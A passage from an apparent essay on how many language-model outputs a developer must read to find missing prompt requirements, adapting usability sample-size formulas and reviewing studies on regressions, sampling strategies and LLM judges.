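The discovery rates behind the average ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. Five people would find 47% of the problems at the lowest rate and 99% at the highest. Finding 85% would take 15 people at the lowest rate and three at the highest. Part of the variation came from the evaluators' expertise. When three groups inspected the same telephone banking system, the rate was 0.21 for people without special training, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of system.

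Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems in a product are easier to find than others. They argued that a single rate could still describe the whole set because independent Poisson processes add up to another Poisson process. That is true of the total number of sightings, but repeated sightings don't add to the number of distinct problems found. They considered the simple model accurate enough for practical purposes, and it fit most of their data closely.

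One of their datasets nevertheless suggests unequal rates. Fifteen people tested a suite of office software and revealed 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person. Nielsen and Landauer's fitted values were 166 problems in total and a rate of 0.12. If every problem had that rate, we would expect only about 50 to affect exactly one person. The excess suggests that many problems were hard to find, and that there were probably more that nobody found.

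Undiscovered problems also distort the average rate, because researchers can only include the problems they know about. Borsci and colleagues describe a correction that James Lewis proposed for this. If *n* people find a set of problems, *p* is the average share of that set found by one person, and *s* is the share found by only one person, then the corrected rate is:

½ × [*p* / (1 + *s*) + (*p* − 1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*)]

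For the office software, *p* is 0.16, *s* is 76/145 = 0.52 and *n* is 15, so the corrected rate is about 0.10. The uncorrected rate implies that 11 people would find 85% of the problems, and the corrected rate implies 19. A developer could use the same correction with outputs in place of people, but the correction still produces a single average, so it doesn't solve the problem of unequal rates.

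Other researchers soon found products for which five people were too few. Borsci and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Spool and Schroeder in which 49 people tested four websites, and it took considerably more than five to find 85% of the problems. They also cite a later study that found only 35% of the problems. If five people find 35%, the average discovery rate is about 8%.

The spread between groups of five in Faulkner's experiment, *Beyond the five-user assumption*, from 55% of the problems to 99%, is more than the simple model would predict for a typical product. If a product had 41 problems, the average in Nielsen and Landauer's data, and all were independent with a rate of 0.31, about 95% of groups would find between 73% and 96% of them. Perhaps some of Faulkner's users were much better at exposing problems than others, or perhaps certain problems tended to occur together. (A product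 with fewer problems would also produce more variation.)

The five-user rule stayed in use despite the criticism. Borsci and colleagues examined 50 works from 2001 to 2009 that cited Nielsen and Landauer. Thirty-one adopted the five-user assumption, many of them while acknowledging its limits, and 19 criticised it. In 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration used Faulkner's results in draft guidance that recommended testing medical devices with 15 people. Fifteen is more cautious than five, but no fixed number can be right for all products, because the number needed for the same result varied fivefold between products in Nielsen and Landauer's data.

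### What carries over to reading outputs

The formula also applies to model outputs, and an average rate still makes a small sample look better than it is, but the figure of five users does not carry over. A test user typically performs a whole set of tasks and sees much of the product, while an output is a reply to one request. If a requirement has a discovery rate of 0.02 per output, a reader needs about 18 outputs to have the 31% chance of discovering it that Nielsen and Landauer report for one user. Five users would correspond to about 92 outputs.

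Reading an output also costs much less than testing a user. In their example of a medium-to-large project, Nielsen and Landauer assumed that each additional user cost $1,000 and that each problem found was worth $15,000. The ratio of benefits to costs was highest with about three users, but additional users were still worth their cost up to the fifteenth. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour and an itinerary takes three minutes to read, $1,000 pays for reading 333 itineraries. The financial case for stopping after a handful is therefore much weaker for outputs than for users.

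The requirements still hidden after a short reading are not necessarily the unimportant ones. Nielsen and Landauer report that Virzi found severe usability problems much more likely to show up in user tests than less severe ones, which gave usability researchers some reason to hope that the problems they missed were minor. But a severe usability problem often stops a person from finishing a task while the experimenter watches. A missing visa reminder doesn't stop anybody from reading to the end of an itinerary, and the harm comes weeks later at an airport.

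Nielsen's argument for small tests depends on each new test giving another chance to find what the last one missed. Three tests do that if each uses five new people. Similarly, a developer who reads replies to five new requests after each of three revisions has a 96% chance of including at least one request to which a requirement with *r* = 0.2 applies. If the developer reruns the same five requests each time, the chance stays at 67%.

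## What the numbers mean for revising prompts by trial and error

Yang and colleagues use their formula to argue that trial and error is a poor way to find missing requirements. They consider reading more than 29 outputs for every model update or prompt change an excessive workload, and they argue that informal checks of a few examples will not be sustainable. However, their calculation starts a new sample after each change. A developer who reads a few outputs after each of many prompt revisions can accumulate a decent sample.

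### How reading accumulates over revisions

Suppose the trip adviser's developer revises the prompt eight times, for reasons that have nothing to do with visas, and reads replies to four new requests each time, for a total of 32 outputs. If the visa rule has a discovery rate of 0.1 throughout, the chance of discovering it is 1 − 0.9^32, or 97%.

The result is much worse if the developer tries the same four requests after every revision. When a fifth of customers want to go abroad, four random requests have a 59% chance of including a foreign trip, and further revisions don't raise that chance. The table assumes that the model breaks the requirement half the time it applies and that the reader always notices.

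| Revisions | Outputs read | New requests each time, *r* = 0.2 | Same four requests, *r* = 0.2 | New requests each time, *r* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 34% | 34% | 4% |
| 2 | 8 | 57% | 48% | 8% |
| 4 | 16 | 81% | 56% | 15% |
| 8 | 32 | 97% | 59% | 28% |
| 20 | 80 | over 99.9% | 59% | 55% |

Reading all 32 outputs in one sitting would therefore do no better than reading them four at a time. Trial and error fails when the requests don't change or the requirement seldom applies.

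It also depends on the developer having something else to fix. If the visa rule is the only fault left and the developer stops after the first round of four good replies, the developer has a 66% chance of stopping without seeing it. A prompt that starts with many obvious faults may therefore end up better tested than one that looked good from the beginning.

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on whether developers vary their requests. For *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, they watched eight developers change prompts in their own projects, and they mention two who ran the changed prompt on new inputs to check that the change still worked. A developer they interviewed warned that without diverse test data, the prompt will be "really good on the inputs you have".

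They also surveyed 50 developers. Of those who rated the question, 90% said they often or always needed to know how representative their test inputs were, and none of the 72 tools the researchers examined answered it. (Participants rated this question only if they had already described the related task as frequent or helpful, so the share among all developers is probably lower.)

### Why a clean reading expires

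Once developers notice a violation, they know from then on that the requirement exists. If they read a set of outputs and find no violations, that result applies only to the prompt and model that produced the outputs, and may not hold after either changes.

The distinction matters because the model's behaviour changes between versions. If the discovery rate is *q*1 under the first version, *q*2 under the second and so on, the chance of finding nothing in four outputs from each is (1 − *q*1)^4 × (1 − *q*2)^4 × …. If the model always omits the entry rules under four of the eight versions and never under the others, the developer still has a 97% chance of discovering the visa rule. But if the model always mentions the entry rules under the first seven versions and omits them half the time under the eighth, only the last four outputs can reveal the problem, and the chance falls to 34%.

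Yang and colleagues found that changes to a prompt can have this effect on requirements it doesn't mention. Some of the variation between prompts came from requirements that conflicted with one another. When they excluded those, the standard deviation of the scores fell to 0.8% for stated requirements but remained above 7% for unstated ones. For example, whether the trip adviser gave safety guidelines for solo travellers depended heavily on the other instructions in the prompt. Their prompts differed by more than a typical edit, so correcting a typo presumably has less effect.

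Model updates can also cause regressions. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B and found that scores fell in 22.9% of cases. Among unstated requirements, 5.9% fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update, from May to August 2024, made product descriptions 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. On health advice and lesson planning, 4.3% of unstated requirements regressed, compared with 2.3% of stated ones.

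If a prompt omits ten requirements and each independently has a 5.9% chance of such a fall, an update has a 46% chance of causing at least one. But large falls are relatively easy to notice. If the share of replies that meet a requirement drops from 98% to 78%, four outputs have a 63% chance of including a violation, and 13 have a 95% chance. A reader who notices only half of the violations must read 26 outputs for a 95% chance of noticing one.

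Newer models still change in this way, even when the prompt states the requirement. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 300 prompts from IFBench, a test of following explicit instructions, 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a prompt as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score by 1.9 points but made 8.3% of the prompts reliably worse. Moving to GPT-5.6 Sol made 13.3% worse and 6.7% better.

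Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so these shares are probably higher than they would be for ordinary prompts. Formatting also explains most of the latest decline. The average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 when the scorer ignored superficial formatting differences. That is reassuring if a person will read the itinerary, but less so if other software has to process the reply.

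The problem affects models from more than one supplier. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found substantial changes between versions in all six model families it tested on judging search results. Developers also can't easily predict which replies to reread. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested measures such as the new model's confidence and found that no single measure predicted, across all its tasks and updates, which cases would get worse.

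### How often prompts and models change

Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, found 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects, or about five per project. Additions made up 30.1% of the edits and removals only 8.8%, so prompts tended to grow. These counts include only versions that developers saved to the project's history. One developer interviewed by Liang, Yang and colleagues described trying "hundreds of prompts".

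Instruction files for coding agents also grow by small additions. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that 92 of 100 sampled edits changed the substance of the instructions. Edits were typically days apart, which suggests that developers were responding to new needs in the project rather than tuning the wording in a single session.

Models change less often, but the developer may not be able to choose when. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that has had to replace models roughly every 12 months. OpenAI scheduled o3-mini, one of the models in Yang and colleagues' experiment, for shutdown in October 2026.

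*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) uses 5,139 code changes from public projects to study what developers do when a model they rely on is retired. An estimated 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. About 8% of the changes modified a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check whether something that used to work still does. Developers may have read some outputs without recording it, but a developer repairing a broken product probably doesn't have time to read many.

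If a developer makes ten changes and wants a 95% chance of discovering a *q* = 0.1 requirement after each one, they must read 29 outputs per change, or 290 in total. At three minutes each, that takes 14.5 hours. For 200 experimental versions, it would take 290 hours.

Reading that much after every experiment is unnecessary, since customers never see most of the versions. The developer can read a few replies to new requests after each experiment and save the full sample for versions about to go live. A yearly model replacement then requires about an hour and a half of reading. That is fairly manageable in Yang and colleagues' example, but for a requirement with *q* = 0.01, each full sample is 299 outputs and takes 15 hours to read.

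### Confirming that a fix works

Once a developer has noticed a missing visa reminder and added an instruction, checking the fix is easier than finding the fault was. The developer can limit the test to requests for foreign trips and knows what to look for, so *r* is 1 and *d* is close to 1. If the model still breaks the rule at rate *v*, the chance that *N* relevant outputs are all clean is (1 − *v*)^*N*. To rule out a given *v* at the 95% level, the developer needs enough clean outputs to bring this chance to 5% or less.

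| Violation rate to rule out | Clean relevant outputs needed | Average number of random requests containing that many, *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 145 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 295 |

Five clean replies are good evidence that the model no longer omits the entry rules half the time. They are only weak evidence against a violation rate of one in ten, because a model with that rate would produce five clean replies 59% of the time. If the rate was only one in ten before the fix, five clean replies would be the most likely result even if the new instruction did nothing.

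If the model omits the rules half the time, rerunning the failed request once, as many developers would, will suggest a fix half the time even if the prompt hasn't changed. Different foreign trips make a better test, since the new instruction might work for China but not for Brazil. It also helps to include a few domestic trips, to check that the model hasn't started explaining visas to people who don't need them.

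Trying many wordings makes a false success more likely. Suppose a developer keeps rewording the instruction until five replies in a row are clean, but none of the wordings has any effect and *v* stays at 0.5. Each wording has a 3% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is 27%. The developer can guard against this by testing the chosen wording on another set of foreign trips.

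Prompt fixes sometimes fail in practice. Tafreshipour and colleagues looked at 101 projects whose developers had documented a prompt change, but only seven had test cases or example inputs that the researchers could run. The change had its intended effect in four of the seven, no effect in two and an unintended effect in one. Seven projects are far too few to estimate a failure rate. The other 94 may be more informative, because they suggest that few projects kept the tests or inputs needed to check a change.

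A successful fix for one requirement can also make the output worse on another. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, stating one requirement lowered the score of another by more than 5% in about 11.4% of pairs. For example, the requirement to make a code explanation accessible to beginners conflicted with requirements to describe error handling and software libraries, and scores fell by up to 41.1%. Sometimes the conflict is plain from the prompt itself. In one project that Tafreshipour and colleagues examined, the prompt asked for chapters of a meaningful length, and a developer later added "Keep it short!"

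### Why listing every requirement is not a way out

Putting every requirement a developer can think of in the prompt doesn't replace reading outputs, because the list could still miss requirements nobody has thought of. Long lists also make the model follow each instruction less reliably.

Yang and colleagues tested how adding requirements to a prompt affects compliance in Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. When a prompt stated a single requirement, outputs met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Compliance fell by over 5% for more than a third of the requirements, and GPT-4o's score for using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%, with no obvious conflict to explain it.

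On average, stating a requirement in a crowded prompt still worked better than leaving it out. Going from one stated requirement to 19 lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 percentage points, while leaving a requirement out lowered its score by 22.6% in the main experiment. The two figures come from different sets of prompts, but they don't support leaving out a requirement that the model often breaks. It makes more sense to remove instructions that the model would follow anyway, since they take up room without changing the output.

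Long lists of constraints still appear to be difficult for models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 simultaneous constraints. The strongest model's success rate fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. This sounds worse than Yang and colleagues' result partly because an output succeeds only if it meets every constraint. A model that met each of seven constraints 90% of the time, independently, would meet all seven only 48% of the time.

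The same applies to a figure in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of research on this problem. The review describes an earlier benchmark of long, realistic instructions, some of them conditional. The best model fully met fewer than 30% of the instructions.

*LIFT* (2026) is more encouraging about frontier models. It varied how many constraints applied to each section of a document and found that constraints on other sections had only a mild effect on these models, while smaller models continued to get worse. For the trip adviser, this suggests that an instruction about the packing list may interfere little with one about entry rules if each concerns a separate part of the itinerary. Rules about tone or length apply to the whole reply, so they can't be separated this way.

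A prompt optimiser can help decide what to include by trying different versions of a prompt and keeping those that score best. Yang and colleagues built two that use a list of requirements and an automatic check for each. One rewrites the prompt, and the other searches for the subset of requirements most worth stating. On Llama 3.3 70B, with prompts that started with 19 requirements, the optimisers improved scores by an average of 4.8%. The subset optimiser also shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%.

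The gain was much smaller for trip advice, where the score rose from 80.3% to about 81% with either optimiser. A test on code explanations suggests that much of the advantage depends on the budget. A standard optimiser allowed to spend as much money as the version that checked each requirement came within 0.2% of its score, but took 2.8 times as long.

There seems to be no published test of requirement-aware optimisers on the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the gain today is unknown. These optimisers would still not solve the problem of discovering requirements. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) points out that recent optimisers start from task descriptions that are inherently underspecified. If nobody has listed the visa rule, no score depends on it, and an optimiser will add it only by luck.

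### Do developers really miss conditional requirements?

Yang and colleagues did not run a user study, and nobody in their experiments read outputs to look for a missing requirement. They acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply in practice. Their evidence about what developers miss is indirect. Only 14.3% of the requirements they took from existing prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the whole set.

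That is three requirements, compared with the roughly eight expected at the whole set's rate of 40%. But the researchers used only three existing prompts, all published examples from Anthropic, Google and a collection of custom chatbots. The people who wrote them may have kept them short and general so that others could adapt them, whereas a company may have added conditional rules to its own prompt over months of complaints. A language model proposed all the other requirements in the set, so 40% isn't a neutral standard for what a prompt should contain.

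The people who wrote these prompts might also have known about other conditional requirements and trusted the model to meet them. That would have been a mistake, since models met unstated conditional requirements less than half as often as unstated global ones, but a different mistake from never having thought of them.

*Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for coding prompts. In the study, 15 professional developers wrote prompts for three programming tasks, and a language model scored the prompts from 0 to 100 on eight qualities. The average was 80 for clarity but only 53 for error handling, which included edge cases, and 51 for stating constraints. The developers then spent an hour with a tool that asked questions such as what a function should do with an empty list. Afterward, their prompts for new tasks scored 69 for error handling and 66 for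 constraints.

This suggests that the developers could think of unusual cases when something prompted them to, but the study had no control group, so practice might explain some of the improvement. The prompts were also for one-off tasks, and the researchers had deliberately removed detail from the task descriptions. Together, the two studies make it plausible that developers overlook conditional requirements, but they don't show how often, or how many of these requirements developers would find by reading outputs.

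### The case for informal checks

van der Maden and colleagues argue that earlier researchers were wrong to treat informal checks as a stopgap until better metrics arrive. They consider such checks a necessary adaptation to language models, for reasons that the sample-size formula doesn't address. Public benchmarks measure general ability, which may have little to do with a particular product. Often there is no agreed right answer to compare an output with. And a low score doesn't tell a developer what to change, a problem that affected 17 of the 19 practitioners they interviewed. One said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve on without knowing what caused it.

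Reading can also reveal a quality that nobody has thought to measure. One team in the study tested a chatbot with a range of users, and a young Black woman told them it seemed patronising, though it hadn't seemed so to the team. Yang and colleagues' automatic checks would not reveal such a quality, because each one tests a requirement that is already on the list.

This defence is compatible with the arithmetic. A patronising tone can affect any reply, so *r* is 1, and a reader who would find half of the replies patronising has a 97% chance of noticing the fault within five replies. Informal checks work well for faults that are common and obvious to the reader. The team apparently almost never noticed this fault themselves, so they needed a different reader rather than a larger sample.

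The argument is weaker for the visa rule. A developer with a good feel for itineraries still won't discover a missing visa reminder if every trial request is for a domestic trip. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed practitioners about their own work, and didn't measure how many faults the informal checks found or missed. The interviews show that practitioners value these checks and have reasons for using them, but not that reading a handful of outputs is enough.

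Some of the practitioners had already made their checks more systematic. A designer working on a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, read the replies aloud and recorded marks in a large spreadsheet. The marks were still subjective, but they covered a range of cases. A data scientist working on tools for law enforcement prompted models informally to decide what to look for, then generated a larger set of responses with different prompts, models and settings for users to rate.

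## Reducing the number of outputs a person must read

A developer who doesn't have time to read 299 itineraries can try to raise the discovery rate. Doubling *r*, *v* or *d* roughly halves the reading. Better-chosen requests raise *r* or *v*, while a checklist or an LLM judge raises *d*. These methods can greatly reduce the reading, but they help most when developers already know what they are looking for. Most of them are therefore better for checking a requirement somebody has already named than for discovering an unknown one.

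### Reading only the relevant requests

In the example from Yang and colleagues, the developer must read 29 outputs because the requirement applies to only 20% of inputs. If the developer reads only replies to inputs where it applies, *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and five outputs are enough. The reduction is larger for rarer conditions. For a requirement that applies to 2% of inputs, the number falls from 299 to five.

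To filter requests this way, the developer has to know the condition but doesn't have to know the requirement. A developer who has never thought about visas can still decide to read five replies about foreign trips because foreign trips seem different from domestic ones. Those five replies will probably include one that omits the entry rules, and they also show how the model handles whatever else matters abroad, such as vaccinations. The developer still has to notice the omission, and someone who notices only half of such omissions needs to read 11 replies instead of five.

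### Sampling every category of request

A developer who doesn't know which condition matters can sort requests into categories and read some replies from each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose the trip adviser's requests fall into ten categories. City breaks make up 60% of requests and trips to national parks only 2%. The prompt omits two requirements, and the model breaks each of them half the time it applies:

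- Replies about national parks should mention park rules.
- Replies about city breaks should warn that many museums close on Mondays, which matters for a fifth of those trips.

The table gives the chance that a developer who notices every violation discovers each requirement by reading 50 outputs.

| Missing requirement | 50 random requests | 5 from each category | 30 random, plus 2 from each category |
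|---|---|---|---|
| Park rules | 39% | 97% | 82% |
| Museum closures | 95% | 41% | 87% |

Equal sampling makes the park rules easy to find because it includes five park requests, while a random sample of 50 would contain one on average. It also cuts city breaks from about 30 to five, so the developer will probably miss the museum closures. A mixture of equal and random sampling gives a good chance of finding both, and is safer for a developer who can't tell where the missing requirements are.

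The categories must also match the condition. Suppose the developer puts park trips in a broader category, outdoor holidays, which makes up 20% of requests, and only a tenth of the requests in that category involve a park. Five replies from the category have a 23% chance of revealing the park rules, which is worse than random sampling.

Categories based on topic alone can mix simple requests with detailed ones. A request to plan a week in Japan triggers fewer conditional requirements than the same request with a toddler, a wheelchair and a nut allergy. In *PROMPT2BOX*, Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a program to represent each request as a box, so that the box for a general request contains the boxes for more specific versions of it. Grouping requests this way identified 13.5% more weaknesses across 17 models than grouping them by similarity of topic alone. The study defined a weakness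 as a group of requests with low quality scores, not a missing requirement, so the result supports separating simple requests from detailed ones but provides little evidence of how large the benefit would be.

### Generating unusual requests

If the log contains few unusual requests, or the product has no log yet, a model can write some. A developer might ask it for 50 requests that a travel company would find awkward, and get examples such as a trip for a fifteen-year-old travelling alone or for someone with two passports. If a fifth of the generated requests involve national parks, compared with 2% of real ones, the number of outputs a person must read to find the park rules falls from 299 to 29.

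*ProbeLLM* (2026) automates a similar search for factual and reasoning errors. It starts from existing tests, uses a model with software tools to write new questions and answers, and groups the failures. It found many errors in both proprietary and open-weight models on all five sets of questions it started from. Models with higher error rates also tended to show more kinds of failure (correlation 0.86).

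*ProbeLLM* can count failures without a human reader because each of its questions has a right answer. An itinerary doesn't have one, so the developer still has to read the replies to generated requests and recognise what is wrong with them. Generated requests also don't show how often a fault affects customers, so before adding an instruction about travellers with two passports, a developer should check the log or ask customer service whether such people use the product. A model that never mentions visas when it plans a trip may not mention them when it generates requests either, so it helps to generate requests with a different model or collect a few from colleagues.

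### Listing requirements before reading

A developer can also start from the other end, by writing down candidate requirements and then testing whether the model meets them. Yang and colleagues compiled their 60 requirements from three sources:

| Source | How they obtained the requirements | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing prompts | A model extracted requirements from prompts published online | 35% |
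| Brainstorming | A model imagined how the product might fail and proposed requirements | 23.3% |
| Error analysis | A model criticised replies from three small models and suggested what was missing | 41.7% |

Removing near-duplicates left about 40 candidates per task, and the overly specific ones were then dropped. The three reviewers for each task needed no more than 20 minutes each, so a small team could do the same in an afternoon. The instructions to the model are also worth copying. Each requirement had to test exactly one thing and be checkable with a yes or no, so "the output should provide examples" was acceptable, but "the output should be interesting" was not.

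The shares describe the final list and don't measure how well each source works. Without an instruction, the models met requirements from error analysis least often, so a developer with time for only one source should probably choose error analysis. Some of that difference comes from the method itself, because error analysis starts from models' mistakes. Error analysis works even for a developer with no customers yet, since the researchers used only 30 inputs per task at this stage.

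People can also get better at writing requirements. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues randomly assigned 30 novices either to learn standard prompt-writing techniques or to practise stating requirements for products such as a trip adviser. The requirements group got automated feedback on what they had left out or worded unclearly. Their scores rose by 20%, compared with 1% for the group that learned standard techniques. A gap remained even after an automatic optimiser was run on the prompts.

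That is a large difference for a short course, but the test was easier in one respect than a developer's job. Participants saw examples of the finished product in conversation and had to write a prompt that would reproduce it, so they could infer the requirements from the examples. A developer of a new product has no such examples. The training shows that people can learn to look for requirements and put them into words, but not whether they would think of visas on their own.

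The same limitation affects lists that a model derives from the prompt. For *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,087 prompts that developers had shared publicly and used GPT-4o to write 12,623 criteria for checking the outputs, or about six per prompt. The model first listed criteria, then looked for any it had missed, then removed bad ones. Human reviewers found that the first list lacked an average of 1.35 criteria per prompt and contained 1.1 that didn't belong. After all three steps, the reviewers added fewer than 0.02 per prompt and removed fewer than 0.2.

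However, Vir and colleagues counted a criterion as good if the prompt stated it or a reader could trace it to the prompt, and the second step searched only for criteria that the prompt stated explicitly. A nearly complete list in this sense covers what the developer wrote, so it would include the trip adviser's ban on bookings but could still omit visas. These criteria help test whether the model follows its instructions, while brainstorming and error analysis are better for finding missing instructions.

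### Why a named requirement is cheaper to test

Once "mention entry rules on foreign trips" is on a list, the developer only has to check the requirement, not discover it. As when confirming a fix, *r* is 1 and *d* is close to 1. Reading is also faster, because checking whether an itinerary mentions visas takes seconds instead of three minutes.

Suppose a prompt omits 20 requirements, each of which applies to 2% of requests, and the model breaks each one half the time. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20 by undirected reading, a reader who notices every violation must read 594 outputs, and one who notices half must read 1,191. If all 20 are already on a list, the developer must read nine relevant outputs for each, or 180 outputs, and fewer if some requests are relevant to several requirements.

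The advantage of a list disappears for common requirements. If each of the 20 requirements applies to a fifth of requests, a reader who notices everything finds them all in 57 outputs, while reading nine separate outputs per requirement would take 180. A list is most useful for requirements that seldom apply or are hard to notice.

A list of candidate requirements can't help with any requirement that isn't on it. About 40 candidates per task is also far too many to put into the prompt untested, since models follow each instruction less reliably when the prompt is long. The developer can use the checks to see which candidates the model already meets without being told.

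### Sampling towards failure

Choosing relevant requests raises *r*, and a developer can also raise *v* by choosing requests on which the model is more likely to fail. Suppose the trip adviser suggests something dangerous in 1% of itineraries, and 90% of those itineraries are for mountain trips, which make up a tenth of requests. The violation rate is 9% for mountain trips and about 0.1% for other trips. A reader who notices every dangerous suggestion needs 299 random itineraries for a 95% chance of finding one, but only 32 itineraries for mountain trips.

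The developer may be wrong about the mountains, so it is prudent to take half of the sample from mountain trips and half from other trips. This requires 65 itineraries, but it still finds the fault much faster than random reading and gives some chance of finding dangers elsewhere.

The fault is more common in the resulting sample than in real requests, but *importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each result by its category's share of real requests divided by that category's share of the sample. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for mountain trips and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the rest. If the developer reads 900 itineraries of each kind, they should find about 81 dangerous suggestions among the mountain trips and one among the others. The raw failure rate is 82/1,800, or 4.6%. The weighted rate is (81 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/1,800, which gives the correct 1%. Somebody who only wants to discover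 the fault can ignore the weights.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing 200 test cases for DistilBERT, a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Random samples contained 16 to 23 errors on average, depending on the dataset. Grouping the reviews by the model's confidence in its label and sampling across the groups found 70 to 79 errors, but estimated the overall error rate less accurately than random sampling. Sampling uncertain cases more often, and weighting the results to correct for this, found 68 to 85 errors and estimated the rate more accurately than grouping did. One combination of methods found only 4 to 10 errors, so a badly designed scheme can find fewer failures than random sampling.

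DistilBERT gives a probability for each of two labels, so its uncertainty is easy to measure. No equally simple number shows how likely an itinerary is to omit something, and a model can assign high probability to a reply that breaks a requirement it was never given.

### Learning where the failures are

In the mountain example, the developer guessed where the dangerous suggestions would be. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to learn this from the failures themselves. Five nines means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating that failure rate with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million random trials, so they looked for a method that needs fewer.

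One study varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each problem. Three small models answered each version several times, and the most common answer counted as the model's answer. The errors clustered heavily. For one model, 86% of the errors on a problem about sweetened coffee occurred when the amount of water was 1. The model treated "1 cup" as a unit of measurement and converted it into teaspoons. For the other two models, a single value accounted for 82% and 81% of the errors on one of the problems.

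The algorithm begins by drawing every value with equal probability. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures, and after ten rounds most of the problems it draws are ones the model tends to get wrong. It keeps between 10% and 50% of the draws random, to cover failures it may have missed, and uses weights to recover the true failure rate. Compared with random sampling, this reduced the number of trials needed for an equally precise estimate by a factor of up to 156, and by a factor of more than two in most tests.

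The largest gain depended on how many times the model answered each problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite produced the 156-fold gain when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. With four answers, the gain for the same model and problem was about 6%. Taking the most common answer removes one-off mistakes and leaves the systematic ones, which are easier to predict. A trip adviser normally sends its first answer to the customer, so a developer should expect gains nearer the bottom of the range. Kim and colleagues also warn that the method helps little when errors are spread evenly.

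The algorithm also can't adjust its sampling until it finds a failure, which it needs an automatic check to detect. It would therefore help a developer measure how often the trip adviser breaks the visa rule, but not discover that the rule is needed. The same idea is still useful when reading by hand. After finding one itinerary without entry rules, a developer should read the outputs for similar requests before returning to random ones, since those will probably include more failures.

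### Making a rare behaviour happen

Sometimes a developer already knows about a rare fault and wants more examples of it, for example to write a better instruction or to plant them in a test of how much readers notice. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 replies, collecting 20 examples takes about 200,000 replies. The developer could instead tell the model to misbehave and study what it does.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such shortcuts produce realistic examples. They used a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million short replies to each of 20 prompts, and searched the replies for easily recognised behaviours such as swearing or mentioning goblins. This gave them 21 tasks, each with a behaviour that occurs naturally in one in 100,000 to one in ten replies, and genuine examples for comparison. To succeed, a method had to produce the behaviour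 in at least 10% of its replies. They then measured how closely those replies resembled the genuine ones.

No method produced realistic examples with few runs of the model. Giving the model special instructions, or altering its internal activity to encourage the behaviour, required fewer runs, but the examples stopped becoming more realistic after about 100,000. Fine-tuning the model (training it further) on genuine examples eventually produced better results, but it needed about a million runs to catch up, largely because someone must first find the genuine examples.

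Replies to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged" show the difference. Genuine replies that contained a swear word were otherwise ordinary explanations, while a model whose internal activity the researchers had altered produced swear words in the middle of gibberish. The methods that used less compute also gave unrealistic examples on two larger models, and every method did worse on two harmful behaviours that required a judge to recognise.

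Instructing the trip adviser to leave out the entry rules will produce plenty of itineraries without them, but these may differ from the ones where the model omits the rules without being told to. If the natural failures happen mostly when a user asks for a short reply, the forced ones won't show that pattern. Forced examples are good enough for testing whether a checker can recognise an omission, but they are poor evidence about its cause. All of this again requires someone to have named the behaviour beforehand.

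### Letting a model read first

Suppose a developer has 1,000 itineraries, of which ten break the visa rule. An LLM judge checks them all, catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the good itineraries. It flags nine of the ten bad ones and 49 or 50 of the 990 good ones, so a person has about 59 to read, nine of which contain a real violation. If *p* is the share of outputs that violate the requirement (*r* × *v*), *s* the share of violations that the judge catches and *f* the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, then

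outputs to read = *N* × (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs with ten violations.

| Violations caught | Good outputs wrongly flagged | Outputs to read | Real violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 59 | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 108 | 9 |
| 90% | 1% | 19 | 9 |
| 70% | 5% | 57 | 7 |

When violations are rare, the amount of reading depends almost entirely on false alarms, because there are so many good outputs to flag by mistake. The catch rate determines how many violations the person never sees.

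A developer who only wants to find one violation can stop earlier. About 15% of the flagged itineraries contain a violation, compared with 1% of all itineraries. A reader who notices every violation therefore has a 95% chance of finding one in 18 flagged itineraries, but would need 299 random ones for the same chance. The judge has to process about 308 itineraries to flag 18. The low-prevalence effect should also be weaker, because violations are more common among the flagged itineraries.

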